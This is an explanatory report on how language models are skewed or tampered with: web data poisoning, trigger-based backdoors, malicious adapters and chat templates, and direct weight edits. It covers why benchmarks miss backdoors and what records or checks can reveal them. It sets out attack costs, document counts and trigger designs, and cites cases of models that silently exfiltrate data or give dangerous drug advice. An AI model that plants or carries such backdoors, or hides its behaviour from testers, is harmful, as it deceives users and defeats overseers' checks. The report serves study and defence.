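# Biased and tampered AI models: harmful answers, training transparency and detection

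## Where a model can be changed between training and answer

A language model is a program that answers a question by producing a likely continuation of the text, a few letters at a time, which a chatbot displays as a reply. People ask these models about medicines, contracts and elections, and some of the replies mislead or endanger them. Sometimes the model has made a mistake. In other cases the text it learned from was biased, the company behind it wanted a certain kind of answer, or an outsider planted material in its training data or altered a copy after release.

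Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks three chatbots whether they can also safely take ibuprofen. A sound model answers that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, and that a pharmacist should check it. A skewed model, whose training text included a lot of painkiller marketing, gives a reassuring answer that doesn't mention the kidneys. A tampered copy of the sound model gives the sound answer unless the question names one particular brand of ibuprofen, in which case it answers that the two drugs are perfectly safe together. Someone who reads only "perfectly safe" can't tell whether the answer came from the skewed model, the tampered one, or a sound model that made a mistake.

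### How an answer comes about

A model stores what it has learned in its weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as layers of connected nodes and a weight as the strength of one connection. Large models have billions of weights. During training, the model makes a prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats. Because engineers don't write the weights by hand, nobody can check a model by reading its weights as they would a text.

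Developers and data workers first collect an immense number of text examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. More people can influence this stage than any other, because developers may collect what anyone publishes on the web. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term data poisoning for cases where an adversary controls part of the training data. Whatever gets past the filters goes into the model, and so reaches everyone who uses the model or a product that another company builds on it.

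Pretraining, the largest stage, comes next. The developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little ability to hold a conversation. The developer's staff control this stage, along with any company that rents them the computers. A change to the training code here also affects everyone who uses the model.

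Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how a model behaves. People write example answers for the model to imitate. A common second step is human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A separate model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the main model towards answers that score well. The people who write the examples, rate the answers and write the rating instructions all influence the replies that every user gets. Organisations other than the developer can also fine-tune a model. A hospital group might download one and train it on its own letters, and some companies let customers pay to fine-tune their closed models. Those changes affect only the people who use that version.

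Who can change a model's weights after training depends on how the developer releases it. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, where outsiders cannot edit them. The company often keeps fine-tuning the model after release, so the version behind a product name may differ from last month's. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares such a model in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* to a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". Editing a copy does not change the original, but it affects people who download the edited copy and customers of any business that unknowingly builds on it.

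Model weights usually come with other files, which matter nearly as much. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of an existing model. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, recommends adapters as easy to share, store and load in its guide *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a malicious adapter can change a model's behaviour without modifying its base weights. A user could therefore confirm that the main file matches the developer's original and still get altered answers.

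The chat template is even easier to overlook. A model continues a single run of text, so the template joins the separate messages of a conversation into one, with markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes this process and explains that a model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers. Every message passes through the template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) considers a distributor who changes only this file, not the weights or the training data, and republishes the model. Anyone who downloads that copy gets the altered template, and they have little reason to check it, since many people treat a high download count as a sign of safety. An attacker could also replace the code that loads the model or the tokenizer, which splits text into the short pieces, called tokens, that a model processes.

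A model's answers can also be changed through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a product's operator gives the model before the user's message. It might begin "You are a helpful financial assistant" and continue with pages of rules. The operator can rewrite it in minutes. The change applies to all users of that product and nobody else, and users do not normally see the prompt. Many products also fetch documents or web pages while answering and add them to the text the model continues. Anyone who can edit those sources can influence the replies that draw on them, without access to the model.

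Finally, an attacker can change a model through the drivers, firmware or accelerator chips of the machine it runs on. A program on the same machine can sometimes alter memory it has no permission to access, an attack known as Rowhammer. Such changes affect only the answers from that machine.

### Four causes of a harmful answer

The ibuprofen user's bad reply could have had four causes. The first is ordinary error. Even systems that do well on complex tasks produce made-up citations, biographies and facts, which researchers call hallucination. Nobody plans these mistakes, and they need not favour anyone.

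Skew is a systematic lean in a model's answers, and it is often unintended. For example, most training data comes from Western sources, and models do best on tasks in English. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* lists low-quality or biased data as an AI supply chain risk but marks it "not an intentional attack". The cyber security agencies of eight countries issued this guidance jointly in March 2026.

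A developer can also deliberately make a model favour certain answers, through the content rules that guide fine-tuning or through the system prompt. Many of these choices are sensible, such as a rule that the model should send dosage questions to a pharmacist. A rule that it should never criticise the owner's products would work the same way. The joint guidance tells buyers to look at ownership because control and influence can affect bias and may change over time.

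That leaves tampering by someone else, meaning a change that the developer, or whoever now runs the model, did not make or agree to. This includes planting documents and editing files.

These categories depend on what people intended, so the text a model produces doesn't show which one applies. If a web crawler picked up the painkiller marketing by chance, the result is unintended skew. If the manufacturer published hundreds of pages hoping crawlers would collect them, the result is data poisoning. The training text and the weights could be identical in both cases.

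A model can also give different answers to the same question, so one answer may not show whether the model is sound, skewed or tampered with. Suppose the sound model wrongly reassures the user once in 100 tries and the skewed model 60 times in 100. The tampered copy does so once in 100 tries, except when the question names the brand, and then 99 times in 100. Any of the three could give a single wrongly reassuring answer. Asking the question 100 times would separate the skewed model from the sound one, but it would expose the tampered copy only if the tester happened to name the brand. No number of repeats would establish whether the skew was accidental or deliberate, which requires looking at what the developer knew and decided.

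### Backdoors and triggers

The tampered copy in the example has a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the idea as a rule with two branches. Let *x* be the input, *y* the output, and *T* the trigger. The model's probability of producing *y* in reply to *x* is then

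```
P(y | x) = P_target(y | x)      if x contains T
P(y | x) = P_baseline(y | x)    if it does not
```

P_baseline is the model's normal spread of possible answers, and P_target is the spread the attacker wants. The same weights produce both, and nothing in the weights file separates them or labels one as malicious.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a harmless worked example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Peru by someone who thinks it may be Quito, it answers Lima. Some of its training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and in those the answer goes along with the user's suggestion. After training, the model still corrects the user in ordinary questions, but it answers Quito when the Peru question begins with the phrase.

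Two measurements describe such a model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and unchanged clean accuracy, since an owner would notice a drop in accuracy. Clean accuracy in Khilar's models was about 0.88.

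A backdoor's trigger can be any condition that the model can learn to respond to, not only a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes some that respond to the topic of a request. It also describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, so a user is very unlikely to set one off by accident. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is scattered across the turns of a conversation, and other work in which the trigger is fine-tuning, so people who download a model and adapt it would switch on the behaviour themselves.

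Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, are badly suited to finding any of this. If a fraction *f* of the questions contains the trigger, the score comes out as

```
score = (1 − f) × clean accuracy + f × accuracy on triggered questions
```

and when *f* is zero the second term vanishes. The attacker has every reason to keep *f* at or near zero. A trigger has to be rare in normal use, as NIST notes, or users would become suspicious. Imagine a trigger that turns up in one question per million. A benchmark of 10,000 questions then has about a 1% chance of containing it even once, and a single wrong answer would lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point. The score is accurate, but it measures only the baseline branch.

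Deliberate guessing does little better. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in a model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. That vocabulary allows nearly six billion billion four-token sequences, and a tester would not know the length in advance.

A benchmark is a black-box test, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so anyone with access to a chatbot can run one. A white-box test can also examine the model's weights and internal activity, so it does not depend entirely on someone typing the right words. Because it requires the weights, only the company and those it gives access can run one on a closed model, while anyone with a large enough computer can run one on an open-weight model.

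### What the records could settle

Records can resolve some questions that neither kind of test can. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A digital signature ties a file to its publisher. An AI bill of materials lists a model's components and, ideally, its training sources and known limitations. The joint guidance recommends all of these, and a registry of the versions an organisation has tested and approved.

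| Point of change | Who has access | Whom a change reaches | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes online; data suppliers; the developer | Every user | Dataset hashes and change history; list of sources |
| Pretraining | Developer's staff; computing provider | Every user | Training logs; history of the training code |
| Fine-tuning and feedback | Developer and raters; later, anyone adapting a copy | Every user, or users of the adapted version | Example sets; rating instructions; bill of materials naming the base model |
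| Weight file | The company if closed; anyone, on their own copy, if open | Every user, or users of that copy | Hash or signature to compare with the developer's; version registry |
| Adapter | Whoever trained or reposted it | Those who load it | Its own hash or signature |
| Chat template, tokenizer, loading code | Anyone who repackages the model | Users of that copy | Comparison with the developer's original files |
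| System prompt and fetched documents | The operator; authors of the documents | Users of that product | Prompt version history; log of documents fetched |
| Hardware | Machine's operator; sometimes other programs on it | Users whom that machine serves | Signed drivers and firmware; verified boot; system logs |

NCSC New Zealand cautions that a matching hash verifies a file against its source but does not reveal changes made before publication. If a developer unknowingly trains on planted documents and then signs the model, every later check of the file will pass. Evidence of the planted documents would have to come from the data and training records, and companies hold most of both. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models were made.

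## Poisoned training data

An outsider can poison a model during pretraining without handling it, by publishing text that other people's software may collect into a training set. Most of that text never gets there. The size of the threat depends on how much does and on how much poisoned text it takes to affect a model.

### From a web page to a training set

Collecting training data usually starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. It supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Software extracts the readable text from each page and discards menus and layout. Filters then drop pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or of low quality. The remaining text is far more than any team of people could read.

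Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of a stranger's text would survive this. They looked at comment sections, where members of the public can add words to a page they don't own. Of 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl, 3.4% had one. The researchers replaced the comments in their own saved copies with planted text, then ran the extraction and filtering software. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that held them passed the filters:

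```
P(in training set) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters)
                   = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055
                   ≈ 0.0013
```

That is about one page in 750, which is still twice the share of Dolma 3 documents that come from Wikipedia (0.067%). Someone who wanted 250 planted documents in the final dataset would have to go through roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with the automated posting that spammers already do. Online advertisements would not work, because their text doesn't appear in the pages that crawlers store. The estimate leaves out any spam protection the sites run, since nobody posted anything on live sites, and a commercial developer's filters may be stricter than Dolma 3's.

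In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could get material into a training set, which researchers had long assumed. Large image datasets of the time were mostly lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who downloaded the images later got whatever those addresses returned at that point. Some of the domains had lapsed and were for sale. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million. They bought a few of the lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that an attacker could have tampered with. They also replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M, and the model they trained on it misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time.

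Wikipedia had a different weakness. Its volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever a page contained when it was copied. Carlini's team reported both problems to the people responsible, and six of the ten datasets they examined added hash checks, which detect whether a file has changed since the maintainer listed it. Those attacks are harder now, but hash checks can't detect text that was already false when the crawler first copied it.

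### How many documents it takes

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, often 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models are safer because they train on much more text. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens, and an attacker would have to control 0.1% of them, which is 260 million tokens or about 155,000 documents.

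Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The UK government's AI Security Institute did the work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and its *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes it as the largest study of data poisoning to that date. The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight pairings of model size and dataset. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each dataset and ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, for 72 models in all.

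The planted behaviour was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team chose it partly because it shows up in a base model, with no fine-tuning first. They scored it with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is:

```
perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i) )
```

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of each token given the text before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as random picks from 50 equally likely tokens. The team judged that a rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken.

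One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor. With 250, the backdoor worked in models of every size tested, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for a model of the same size made little difference. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoors appeared after about the same fraction of training in models of every size.

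The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the planted documents made up 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. The last column below gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed under the older assumption.

| Weights | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents for a 0.1% share |
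|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which might explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Extra clean text might dilute the poison, but the larger model trained on it also picks up rare patterns more quickly. A simpler reason is probably also that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to respond to it differently. Under the two-branch rule for backdoors, clean text trains the baseline branch and has little effect on the other. That would be consistent with the runs in which a model of the same size was trained on four times as much clean text and still learned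 the backdoor.

A second set of experiments tested a subtler behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. The researchers resumed training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, and varied the poisoned share of the new text from 0.1% to 5%. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger did not cause the switch. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had about the same attack success rate, whatever the share. However, the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The team suspects that the number of separate adjustments matters, but leaves this for others to test.

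Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Even when they raised the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, behaved the same way. Both models kept refusing harmful requests that came without the trigger.

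These results have limits. Gibberish and a change of language are low-stakes behaviours that a user would notice at once. A model with 13 billion weights is small compared with those most people use. When the researchers trained the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoors slowly faded, at speeds the team couldn't explain. They also didn't check whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. The researchers put the poisoned documents in the dataset themselves, and they rely on Carlini's team for the claim that an outsider could do the same. Carlini's team argued that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens were open to manipulation, equal to about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma.

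### Harder behaviours and later training

Souly's team left open whether a more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up this question with a much more dangerous behaviour. They planted a backdoor that made an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, issue an attacker's command when it met the trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens, with 0.1% of the text poisoned. They then fine-tuned every model on clean data covering instructions, human preferences and command-line tasks.

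The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the 4-billion-weight model produced the command for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. With a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%. All three models were trained on the same poisoned data, so the difference comes from size. The researchers suggest that larger models retain rare associations better through later training.

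The scoring favoured the attacker because a request counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. A chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. Hu's team defend this by arguing that a deployed agent meets the same situation many times. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary command-line tasks, and their benchmark average was 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

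Smaller doses had much less effect. When 0.0005% of the largest model's training text was poisoned using the rare-string trigger, the model produced the command for 1.4% of requests. With twenty times as much poison, the rate was 0.8%. The researchers attributed the lower rate to noise, since they ran each of these doses only once. The smallest dose was 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's models. But these documents were only about 200 tokens each, so they totalled 500,000 tokens, close to Souly's 420,000. A similar amount of planted text therefore had a drastic effect in Souly's experiment and a barely measurable one here. The difference may be partly because the command is harder to teach than gibberish, and partly because this model went through clean fine-tuning, which Souly's pretrained models did not.

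The number 250 worked for gibberish, but it should not be treated as a general constant. Hu's team expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs because the effect grew with model size. That is an extrapolation, since their largest model was less than a third the size of Souly's.

### Falsehoods that need no trigger

A planted falsehood can do harm without any backdoor. If enough training documents contain the false claim that a drug combination is safe, a model may learn the claim and repeat it to anyone who asks.

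In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open dataset, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. That is about six times the planted share in Souly's largest model. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team's senior author works, gives the example of a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to pass on medical errors. According to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when Alber's team used prompts designed to bring them out.

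The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that researchers routinely use to compare medical models, even though no trigger hid their errors. This is probably because a general medical exam has few questions on the poisoned topics, so wrong answers on them barely lower the score. Alber's team also found that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile came from unmoderated web sources.

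One proposed remedy checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, without changing the model. The graph is a database of medical concepts and the recorded relationships between them, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The check flags medical statements that the graph doesn't support. Because the relationships are fixed, the same statement always gets the same verdict. The method works with any model, and NYU Langone says it runs in close to real time on ordinary consumer hardware.

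The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a figure known as recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really were harmful, and the F1 score combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Alber and colleagues report an F1 of 85.7% and a recall of 91.9%, which imply a precision of about 80%, slightly below the 81.3% that Artsi and colleagues give. At either figure, nearly one flag in five was a false alarm. If harmful answers were rarer in everyday use than in the test, the same error rate on sound answers would make false alarms a larger share of the flags. Answers that mislead by omission are harder to catch. The reply about ibuprofen and lisinopril that never mentions the kidneys may contain no false statement for the graph to contradict.

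Commercial bias can enter the same way. Graf's team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included a little planted praise for one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then compared the probabilities each model gave the two names in matching sentences. A clean model with 1.3 billion weights gave the favoured name the higher probability in 52.5% of cases. This rose to 63.7% when 0.001% of the training tokens were poisoned, and to 71.5% when 0.1% were.

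Two of their runs can be compared with Souly's finding. The smallest model, at a poison rate of 0.01%, was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million weights, at a rate of 0.001%, was trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, although its training data contained eleven times as much text overall. Here too, the number of planted tokens seems to have mattered more than their share of the training data. But this is only one pair of runs, and the effect was weak and averaged over three pairs of companies.

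Fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the bias, especially from the larger models. At the highest poison rate, it cut the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Hu's team found the opposite with backdoors, which were strongest in the largest model after fine-tuning. Perhaps this is because clean examples train a model to answer ordinary questions evenly but don't include the backdoor's trigger. Nobody has tested that explanation by comparing the two kinds of poison directly, and the experiments also differed in many other ways.

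A planted falsehood that needs no trigger is easier to find than a backdoor, because a tester only has to ask about the topic, but it can pass for an accidental error. A backdoor, once found, is much harder to dismiss as an accident, because a model is unlikely to learn by chance to go wrong only after one odd phrase.

### Poisoning as protest

Some projects poison data openly. Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, offers website owners links to an endless supply of corrupted text, mostly computer code with logic errors and other bugs, for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes its founders as people directly involved in developing AI. Futurism, citing the technology site The Register, attributes this to an anonymous source who said the members worked for major US AI companies. The project's website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey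 Hinton's warnings about machine intelligence and states that the project aims to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

Other site owners object more narrowly to the load from AI companies' crawlers, which can visit so often that they slow a site down or knock it offline. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that feeds these crawlers generated nonsense, in the hope that collecting the text will no longer be worth the money.

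Data cleaning can remove most poisoned pages without identifying the poison. In Graf's experiment, the filters removed more than nine in ten of the pages with planted comments, but they removed pages with ordinary comments at nearly the same rate because they selected for general quality. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* makes the common argument that companies clean their data before training. It adds that models for hospitals or banks may be easier targets because they learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. This is plausible, and Souly's fine-tuning runs lend it some support, since a small number of bad examples was enough to poison the models there too.

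There is a better reason to doubt that Poison Fountain will do what it sets out to do. Its aim is to make models worse in general, and that seems to depend on the share of poison, unlike a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of their text was corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text. Writing ε for the corrupted share of the tokens, they found that the damage Δ roughly followed a power law:

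```
Δ(ε) = perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1 ≈ C × ε^a
```

*C* and *a* varied with the size of the model and the length of training. If a model's weights responded smoothly to small amounts of poison, *a* would be 2, and ten times as much clean text would cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured values of *a* weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues think the cause is rare, extreme examples, which carry useful information, so a training method must either let in some poison along with these outliers or lose some of that information.

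They worked this out exactly for a simplified model in which the chance of a value above *t* is *t*^(−*q*). If the number of things to learn grows in step with the data, *a* is *q*/(*q* + 2). If there is far more data than there are things to learn, *a* is 2 − 2/*q*. With *q* = 4, these are 0.67 and 1.5, so a tenfold dilution would cut the damage about fivefold or about thirtyfold. Clean text protects the developer in both cases, although it did not protect against Souly's backdoors. A protest would therefore have to keep growing along with the datasets. However, random corruption is cruder than code with plausible bugs, and buggy code might mainly damage a model's programming, which would barely show up in this measure.

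### What has turned up in deployed models

All the effects of poisoned pretraining data described so far come from models that researchers trained for the purpose. In the experiment closest to a commercial product, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, which changed only their own version of it. This attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, as does poisoning a model and then republishing it.

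Carlini's team looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different images. In a dataset of about 3 million images, only one domain fit, and it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. LAION-400M was harder to judge because websites constantly resize, replace and delete pictures, and by August 2022 about 183 million of its images no longer matched the originals. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. They could not inspect everything, and their search covered only image data from 2022.

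Outsiders can't run the same search on a commercial language model because they don't have its training data. A successful backdoor would also be designed to go unnoticed. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore some evidence against crude, widespread attacks, which would probably have come to light, but very little evidence against careful ones. Reports that propaganda networks write for AI crawlers are a separate matter, since they concern the sources that chatbots draw on.

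Some cases that people call poisoned training data have a different cause. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Pretraining a model takes weeks or months, so the chatbots almost certainly fetched the page while answering rather than learning the claim in training. That makes the problem easier to fix, because an operator can block a bad page in minutes, whereas a falsehood in the weights stays until the developer trains the model further or replaces it.

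## Altered copies of released models

Someone who alters a finished model can check the result before anyone else sees it, and then only needs other people to use that copy. Planting text on the web is less certain, because a crawler has to collect the text and the filters have to let it through. The tampered model in the ibuprofen example, which answers well unless a question names one brand, could have been made by training a copy further, editing its weights directly, changing a file that ships with the weights, or altering the model in the memory of the machine running it.

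### Training a copy further

Many people fine-tune open-weight models for honest reasons and share the results. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works at the code-security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 how easily this can be done maliciously. She first fine-tuned a model to change how it writes names in JavaScript code. The change held even when she explicitly told the model to use the other style, according to her social-media post, quoted in *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*. She then built a backdoor. Digital Trends reports that after ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The work cost under $100 and took about an hour.

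Paxton-Fear's ten examples are far fewer than the 250 documents in Souly's pretraining experiments, but the tasks differ. Souly's models were trained from scratch, while a released model can already write both safe and unsafe code, so the examples probably only had to change which kind it wrote. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to alter, as Hu's team did with pretraining backdoors. Her work was a demonstration by one person and doesn't establish ten as a threshold.

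*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from February 2025, had already described a coding model altered with fewer than 100 examples in 30 minutes on one workstation graphics card. The model inserted the author's script into the web pages it wrote. A second version, meant to detect fraud, classed every email from the author's domain as safe.

The trigger can also be a type of task. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher trained one adapter for each of five open-weight models of different designs. Whenever he asked for a change to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the models included his planted addition in their code. They behaved normally on every other task he tried, so a programmer who never works on the kernel could use such a model for years without noticing anything wrong.

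Some organisations run downloaded models on their own computers to keep their data off foreign servers. Kaplan (2026) argues in *The Mole in the Model* that the model itself may be a threat. He built a model that, when used for drug research, sent data out through an email tool without the user noticing. Running it locally would not have prevented this, because the model needed only permission to send email.

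Further training changes a model file's hash, but how much that helps is disputed. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Paxton-Fear's colleagues, argues that nobody can reliably detect tampering in a model's weights, whereas an analyst can take an ordinary program apart and work out what it does. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a hostile copy is a new file with a new hash, so it does not affect users who stick to the developer's release. It adds that a company offering a closed model can swap the weights without any outsider being able to compare them.

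Comparing a model's hash with the published one works for people who want the original. It does much less for a hospital that wants a version fine-tuned on medical letters. Honest fine-tuning also changes the hash, so a mismatch only confirms that the model was altered, which the publisher has already announced. The hospital would need to know what examples the publisher used and whether to trust the publisher. A signature could at least establish who the publisher is.

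### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also skip the further training and calculate which weights to change. Researchers first developed such methods to correct outdated facts in a model. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used one to insert false facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, all in a single layer (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*).

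Their examples show how altered models could harm patients. One model gave a maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol) above the correct 4,000 mg and high enough to damage the liver. Another described aspirin as safe for all children, although it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. A third gave beta-blockers as the main treatment for high blood pressure, contrary to medical guidelines. A drug company could profit from this kind of error.

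Han's team tested 1,025 false statements. The edits made the correct completion less likely and the false one much more likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The false claims also affected answers to related questions. After the team planted the claim that nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, the model repeated it confidently in several contexts. The edits did not change the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

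These edits had no trigger, but a general test would probably still miss a single one, as it missed the errors in Alber's poisoned models. Many edits at once are easier to notice. Han's team wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 questions linked to the US medical licensing exam and used the statements to alter a version of Meta's Llama-3. The altered model's answers differed from the original's on 36.0% of the questions, though a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong.

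Work of this kind used to need an expert to choose the layer and work out the change. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, published in November 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave the job to DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model. They supplied a plain-English description of the wanted behaviour, a few hundred labelled reviews and a restricted set of tools, but no means of training the target model and no hint about where to edit.

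The attack targeted three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, which had to label film or business reviews as positive or negative. The planted rule made them label positive reviews negative when a particular symbol appeared alone at the end of the prompt. The attack success rate averaged 99.2% across 18 sessions and was 97.6% on the type of review that DeepSeek Flash had not worked with. A session cost $1.74 in model fees on average and took 16.5 minutes with one consumer graphics card.

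Liu's team then ran the edited models through general tests that did not contain the trigger:

| Test | Average change after the edit |
|---|---|
| Seven multiple-choice benchmarks, 6,026 questions | +0.07 percentage points |
| Following written instructions | −0.44 points |
| School maths problems, lenient marking | −0.91 points |
| School maths problems, strict marking | −1.69 points |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | +0.43% |

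The multiple-choice result amounts to about four more correct answers in 6,000. The maths scores fell further, but part of the fall under strict marking came from one of the three models, which often still reached the right number but left out the formatting marker that the strict test requires.

Even a test on the right task can hide the damage if it reports only one score. On one model's clean reviews of the unfamiliar type, wrong labels on positive reviews rose by 0.73 points, while wrong labels on negative reviews fell by 0.55 points. With equal numbers of each, the two nearly cancel:

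```
change in accuracy = −(0.73 − 0.55) / 2 = −0.09 points
```

About 46 of some 4,000 labels had changed, but accuracy moved by less than a tenth of a point. Liu and colleagues recommend counting errors in each direction separately and trying strings that resemble a suspected trigger, because the edited models sometimes misfired on those. When DeepSeek Flash had worked only on business reviews, such strings raised the error rate on film reviews by roughly 9 to 10 points. A tester would still have to guess something close to the trigger.

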